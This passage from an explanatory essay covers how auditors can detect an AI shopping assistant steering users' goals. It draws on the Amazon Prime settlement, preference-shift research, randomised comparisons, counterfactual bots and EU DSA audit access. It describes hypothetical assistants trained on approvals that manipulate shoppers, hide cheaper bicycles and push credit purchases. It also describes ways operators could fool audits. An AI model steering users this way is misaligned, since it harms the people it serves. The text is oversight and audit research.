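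Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, so Amazon can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping."

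Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers* (2025), and said it had always followed the law, as Smith reported in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025). Because Amazon settled, no jury decided whether the disputed clicks amounted to consent.

The Prime case is mainly relevant to the match question. Customers who didn't know they had joined Prime had approved something they didn't want. The bicycle user knew about the e-bike and wanted it, so even a perfectly clear button wouldn't have helped an auditor find out why they wanted it.

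### Why honest confirmation also pays

Operators have commercial reasons to ask honest questions. An assistant that buys the wrong bicycle causes a return, a complaint and perhaps a lost customer. If training counts those costs, a longer horizon can make honesty more profitable, just as it can make avoiding clickbait more profitable. Amazon's settlement shows that unclear approvals can be very expensive.

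The e-book experiment supports this reply too. Persuasion changed which book people chose but didn't make them more likely to keep a book instead of the dollar, so a shop that earned the same on every book would have gained nothing from the persuasion. In the chat groups, some people gave up their books when they learned about the promotion, so a shop that depends on repeat customers has a reason to avoid being caught.

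But most of these benefits come from avoiding mismatches. The operator loses money when it sells an e-bike to someone who wanted a used bicycle. When it sells one to someone it has led to want an e-bike, it loses nothing unless that person finds out about the £280 bicycles or regrets the purchase for some other reason. Its interests therefore tend to align with the user's on the match question but can diverge on the origin question. The operator might sincerely ask users to confirm their goals and still steer those goals.

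### Keeping approvals out of the reward

One safeguard is to let the assistant act on a user's answer but never train it to get more yeses. In the extended Bob example, this removes the 60 for each approval. The operator loses little, because the assistant can still ask questions and follow the answers.

It also leaves the original incentive of 100(H − 2) in place. Users usually say yes before they buy, so a system trained on purchases can learn to collect approvals. Suppose 40% of users who say yes buy and nobody else does. If a new wording raises the approval rate from 50% to 60%, and the additional users buy at the same rate, sales rise from 20% to 24% of sessions. Training on purchases would therefore favour the new wording, even though approvals are not part of the reward.

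Managers who choose between versions of an assistant by comparing approval rates are selecting for approvals, just as training would. OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o shows that good ratings can outweigh experts' doubts. A rule against optimising for approvals would have to cover these decisions as well as training.

The main argument against the safeguard is that it discards useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user who answers "No, I still want a used one" has told the assistant exactly what it misunderstood. A compromise that trained only on refusals could teach the assistant to stop asking for confirmation, because that is the easiest way to avoid them.

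A better compromise would reward the assistant for understanding the user, whatever the user wants. Before showing any products, it could ask the user to describe the goal, restate it in its own words and let the user correct it. The assistant would then receive the same reward for "a used bicycle under £300" as for "an e-bike", and it could not have influenced the answer through its choice of products. This would train the assistant to understand opening requests, but not to recognise a genuine change of mind later.

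The operator could also use approvals but give them little weight. When Han and colleagues cut the weight on hearts to a third, the assistant still received 9.7% more hearts than the ordinary version, its helpfulness score fell by only 4%, and the repetitive goodbyes disappeared. But they noticed the goodbyes because these were ridiculous. It would be harder to notice a problem with a shopping assistant that had learned to ask about e-bikes at just the right moment, because it would look like a good salesperson.

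Keeping approvals out of the reward is still worth doing, because it removes a direct incentive and has few drawbacks. It can't remove the incentive that an auditor creates by accepting a yes as a defence. In the shop example, accepting that defence cut the expected cost of steering from £15 to £2.25 per session. If a recorded yes reduced the cost only to £13, steering would net £7, still less than the honest assistant's £8.

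## What an auditor can check besides the log

If a recorded yes shouldn't excuse the operator, an auditor needs other evidence of why the user's goal changed. The most useful evidence shows what users would have wanted if the system had treated them differently. An auditor can get some of this evidence by comparing recommenders and some by asking users questions that the operator had no reason to ask.

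### A random recommender as the baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a five-step method for predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences.

1. Collect records of what past users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model combines its estimate with an assumed rule for how people choose, predicts the next choice and learns from its mistakes.
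3. Simulate the recommender under test. It shows a list, the model chooses an item, and both go into the history before the next list.
4. Simulate a recommender that picks items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes that follow "natural preference shifts".
5. Flag the recommender under test if its users end up far from where the random one would have left them.

They measure the distance as

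D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜʳ]

Here xₜ describes the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜʳ is what those preferences would have been with the random recommender. Each product is the item's value to someone with the given preferences, and E is an average over simulated sessions. D is large when users value their choices much more than they would have if the recommender hadn't influenced them.

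Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories and compared several recommenders. The table's last column, D, is the difference between the other two.

| Recommender | Value of choices to the users | Value to the same users after random recommendations | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised engagement at the next step | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
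| Maximised long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The second recommender's users valued their choices most, but they would have disliked those choices if they had used the random recommender. The penalty removed most of the distance and reduced engagement somewhat.

An auditor would have to rely on the trained model, which was less accurate. It estimated the second recommender's distance at 3.53 instead of 8.58, and the penalised one's at 1.54 instead of 0.71. It ranked the two correctly but underestimated the larger distance by more than half. An auditor could therefore use such a model to decide which recommender to investigate, but not to measure how much it steers people.

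Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The simulated users' preferences shifted according to what they expected to be shown, whereas a real shopper may change goals after learning that £300 buys nothing safe. Nobody has shown that the results would hold for such shoppers.

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's users with people who could see and consider everything available, but they use random lists as a practical baseline. In their simulation, the random recommender's users also drifted, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders' users, so some of the measured distance came from the baseline.

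Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a model in which people's preferences move towards whatever a system recommends. If real shoppers behave this way, random results will pull them towards whatever the shop stocks most. In a shop with 900 e-bikes and 100 used bicycles, 90% of random results would be e-bikes, so an assistant that steered people towards e-bikes would look natural. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind the baseline promising but its execution lacking, because it ignores whether users welcome a change.

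For the bicycle session, a better baseline would ignore commission and rank everything that meets the user's last typed request by how well it fits. Someone would still have to decide what "fits" means, but this baseline comes much closer to the honest results described in the definition of goal revision.

### Randomised groups of users

An operator can test such a baseline on real users by randomly giving half of them the ordinary assistant and the other half a version that ranks products by fit and describes them all evenly. Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain similar numbers of people with steep routes, expensive bus passes and colleagues who own e-bikes. If more people approve an e-bike with the ordinary assistant, its selection, ordering or persuasion caused the difference.

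This check separates changes that the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway with honest results. It doesn't show whether users would object to the cause. For example, the ordinary assistant might just be better at explaining how a motor helps on a hill.

The test requires some engineering work and may reduce sales in the neutral group. Operators already run comparisons like this on their products, so the bigger risk is that they will rig the test. They could make the neutral version slow and clumsy so that people give up, run the test during a quiet week, or report only the tests that turn out well. They could also steer only a few suggestible users, so that the effect is hard to see in the average. The auditor should therefore fix the two versions, the dates and the outcome in advance, and check the results separately for different kinds of user.

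### Bots that copy a real user

Auditors can run some comparisons without the operator's help. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) asked whether YouTube was pushing people towards extreme political videos or whether those people were looking for them. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of whom watched far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.

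After that, one bot watched the next 60 videos in the real user's history. The others followed YouTube's recommendations, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random video from the home page. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the user, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. If YouTube had been pushing users towards partisan videos, those bots should have watched more of them. An auditor who suspects drift may find a similar result, which points to the users' own preferences.

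The bot experiment doesn't completely clear the recommender, because the real users' histories may already have reflected years of earlier recommendations, and the bots could measure only what happened afterward. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their histories came only from desktop computers.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar after the bots had watched about 30 moderate ones, but a few stayed on the home page for longer.

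An auditor could use both designs to test whether a shopping assistant follows its users or leads them. One test account could keep asking for a used bicycle under £300 while another accepted every suggestion. If even the first account received mostly e-bikes, the assistant wouldn't be responding to the user's interest. A third account could accept an e-bike and then ask for used bicycles again, and the auditor could count how many screens passed before used bicycles reappeared.

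Automated test accounts are cheap, but a bot can't be persuaded to want a product, so these accounts can measure what the assistant offers but not how well it persuades. An operator could also recognise new accounts with no purchases and suspiciously regular typing, and have the assistant treat them more honestly than real shoppers. Using real shoppers' histories, with their permission, would make the accounts harder to spot.

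### Going back to the user

Catch questions measure how often users approve a wording without reading it. Suppose an auditor inserts 200 deliberately wrong restatements and users approve 30 of them, or 15%. If users also approve 94% of wordings that fit, a yes is about 6 times as likely when the wording fits as when it doesn't (0.94 / 0.15). But catch questions can't show whether the user or the recommender changed the goal, because a steered user who reads carefully will pass.

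Confirmation questions with deliberate errors annoy people, and the assistant must correct each error immediately. An operator could also make users seem more attentive than they are by using absurd errors. Someone who rejects "So you're looking for a canoe?" may still fail to notice that a question omits their £300 limit. The auditor should therefore write the questions and base them on realistic errors, such as a correct goal with one condition missing.

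A neutral party, such as a consumer organisation, could instead wait a few days and ask what the user wants to ride to work, without mentioning e-bikes. The answer helps distinguish a lasting want from one that depended on the session. Suppose 80% of goals revised by the user and 50% of those shifted by the recommender survive a week. Survival would then favour revision by a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and fading would favour drift by 2.5.

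False beliefs can easily last a week, however, so the neutral party should also show the user what options were available. The delay is inconvenient, many people won't reply, and those who have already paid may defend their purchase. An operator could defeat the check by offering a discount that ends at midnight, or by showing the user e-bike advertisements on other sites until the question arrives.

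An auditor can show users the path their session took and ask whether they accept it, which is the check closest to the definition of drift. The bicycle user might read: "You asked for a used bicycle under £300. The assistant left out three at £280, showed you 20 e-bikes and earned more by selling you one. Knowing this, would you have gone to see the £280 bicycles?"

Preparing such accounts takes time and requires a complete log. An operator writing its own account could describe the same events as "personalising your results". The auditor's account can mislead too, since indignant enough wording could make people resent an ordinary sales pitch. A user's acceptance of the process isn't conclusive either. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and how it works.

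### What access European law provides

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives some auditors and researchers a right to this kind of evidence. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including AliExpress, Temu, Shein and Zalando (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Amazon lost a court challenge to its inclusion and has appealed. The European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, on 31 August 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The DSA would not protect a shopper in Britain, like our bicycle user, though the same assistant might also serve people in Dublin, where the DSA applies.

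Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and must not hamper their work, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) extends that access to personal data, staff, algorithms and test environments. It recommends testing live systems and sampling the different groups that personalisation creates, which would help to expose an assistant that steers only a few people. It also treats an error in the company's test environment as a misstatement, so an auditor can object if the test version of an assistant is more honest than the live one.

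In principle, an Article 37 auditor could carry out most of the checks above. But the company chooses and hires the auditor, and the audit criteria start from the company's own benchmarks. The audit assesses whether the company meets its duties under the DSA, so it wouldn't settle one shopper's complaint.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many auditors, in the reports published in late 2026, declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating. Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of Shein, which partly concerned how the shop explained its recommender systems and let users change them. The auditors declined because they couldn't see the regulators' confidential evidence, but this left the audits without conclusions on the most suspect matters. Auditors do sometimes contradict their clients. AliExpress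 rated its fraud risk as very low, but FTI Consulting replied that the company hadn't shown its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods to be effective enough.

Under Article 40, researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data or apply to a national regulator for vetted access to the rest, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Vetted access could be very useful here. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists the kinds of data that researchers may request, including what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on different versions, and the prices and characteristics of goods. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a risk to the EU as a whole, so neither an ordinary auditing firm nor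 an individual user qualifies.

Vetted access has started slowly. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened, and learned nearly four months later that its application had failed on five of seven counts, its members write in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May. Regulators had approved none of them by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The catalogues in which companies must describe their data were also still superficial, so it was hard to know what to request.

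Bots are in a better legal position now. In its decision against X, the Commission found that platforms can't use contracts to stop qualified researchers from scraping public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers such data. But Bruns notes that companies and researchers still disagree about what counts as public. A private conversation with a shopping assistant may well not count.

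The DSA also requires very large services to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which an auditor could use as a baseline by comparing it with the ordinary version through test accounts. But a shop could still rank the version without profiling by commission. These rules may change. The Commission opened a public consultation on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish evaluating the DSA by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

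Even auditors with full access depend on data that the company produced. Victor Alamercery of the European Commission acknowledged in November that researchers need to check that data against other sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*.

### Auditing the bicycle session

Suppose an auditor has the good log entry, the full transcript, a randomised comparison and the user's permission to contact them. Before starting, the auditor decides to report "probable drift" if the probability of drift is above 75%, "supported revision" if it is below 25%, and "undetermined" otherwise.

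The auditor first grades everything the user did.

| Time | What the user did | Evidence of what the user wanted | Evidence of who changed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:20 | Typed a request for a used bicycle under £300 | Strong | None yet, but it fixes the starting point |
| 18:31 | Asked how far an e-bike could go on one charge | Weak, since curiosity would explain it | Weak, since the assistant had shown e-bikes for nine minutes |
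| 18:33 | Ignored an offer to show only e-bikes | Almost none | Almost none |
| 18:36 | Answered "Not now" to the same offer | Fairly strong evidence of still wanting to see used bicycles | Useful, since it narrows down when the goal changed |
| 18:40 | Tapped "Yes" after 2.4 seconds | Moderate for an e-bike on credit, none for dropping the £300 limit | Almost none |
| 18:52 | Paid £1,400 | Strong | Almost none, since the used bicycles had gone |

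The refusal at 18:36 is more useful than either approval because it gives the auditor a reason to look closely at the next four minutes. In the transcript, the assistant quotes the monthly price twice during that time and the user types nothing. The user may have been thinking about the hill, but the record contains no new reason.

Next, the auditor checks the merchants' records for the six used bicycles that the assistant left out. All six were in stock at the logged prices, so the user had a false idea of what £300 could buy.

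The baseline comes from 20,000 other people who asked for a used bicycle within a price limit when suitable ones were in stock. Half of them used the ordinary assistant, and 50% of that group approved an e-bike. The other half used a version that ranked by fit, and 20% approved one. If the ordinary assistant discouraged nobody from approving an e-bike, 20 of every 50 approvals would have happened anyway and the assistant caused the other 30. The auditor therefore provisionally puts the probability of drift in our session at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The yes at 18:40 doesn't change this estimate, because everyone who approved an e-bike said yes.

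Finally, the auditor shows the user the path of the session. The user replies, "I'd have gone to see the £280 ones." In the figures invented earlier, 80% of users who revised their own goals would stick with the e-bike after such a disclosure, compared with 40% of steered users. A reply rejecting the e-bike is therefore three times as probable under drift (60% against 20%). This raises the odds of drift to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%, and the auditor finds probable drift.

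That finding depends heavily on the 80% and 40%. If the reply were only 1.5 times as probable under drift, the result would be 69% and the finding would be undetermined. Fortunately, the auditor can estimate both figures. People who approved an e-bike with the neutral assistant had honest results, so their answers show how users who revised their own goals respond. Suppose that 80% of them stick with the e-bike, and that 56% of the ordinary assistant's approvers do. Since 40% of the second group would have approved anyway, the share of steered users who stick with it, s, must satisfy

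0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × s = 0.56

which gives s = 0.4. This assumes that users who revised their own goals would respond in the same way in both groups, although only those with the neutral assistant had already seen the cheap bicycles.

If the user had never answered the auditor, the probability would have stayed at 60% and the finding would have been undetermined, even though the assistant had behaved just as badly.

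Now suppose that the user did answer, but all six used bicycles had been sold that morning. The auditor would need a different baseline, from sessions in which nothing suitable was in stock. If 45% of those users approve an e-bike with the ordinary assistant and 35% with the neutral one, the assistant caused 10 of every 45 approvals, or 22%. The assistant would no longer have hidden any bicycles, and the user might reply that they chose the e-bike because of the hill and the price of a bus pass. If the 80% and 40% still applied, that reply would halve the odds of drift and reduce its probability to about 13%. The auditor would find supported revision, but could still criticise the assistant for never mentioning the £300 limit.

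An auditor can also reach different findings for different conditions. If the user had asked at 18:21, before any e-bike appeared, about something electric for the hill, the auditor could attribute the motor to the user and still suspect that the assistant was responsible for the monthly payments.

### Why a rate is easier to establish than a single case

In the randomised comparison, about 5,000 of the 10,000 people with the ordinary assistant approved an e-bike, compared with about 2,000 with the neutral assistant. The ordinary assistant produced about 3,000 extra approvals, with a margin of error of about 130, so an auditor can be almost certain that it steered thousands of people.

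The auditor can't tell which 3,000 people the assistant steered. Each person had only one session, so nobody can observe what the same person would have done with the other assistant. The people who were steered and the people who would have approved an e-bike anyway all said yes, and their logs may look identical. If the auditor reported drift in all 5,000 cases from the comparison alone, about 2,000 of the findings would be wrong.

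Testing a million more people would shrink the margin of error around the 60%, but the estimate for each individual would still be 60%. Only facts about the particular session, such as the missing bicycles or the user's answer to the auditor, can change that estimate, and these are often unavailable or ambiguous.

The standard of proof can therefore depend on what the finding is for. A regulator could fine the operator for the 3,000 extra approvals without identifying which users were steered. To compensate those users, it could let all 5,000 users return their e-bikes, since most of those who had wanted one for their own reasons would keep it.
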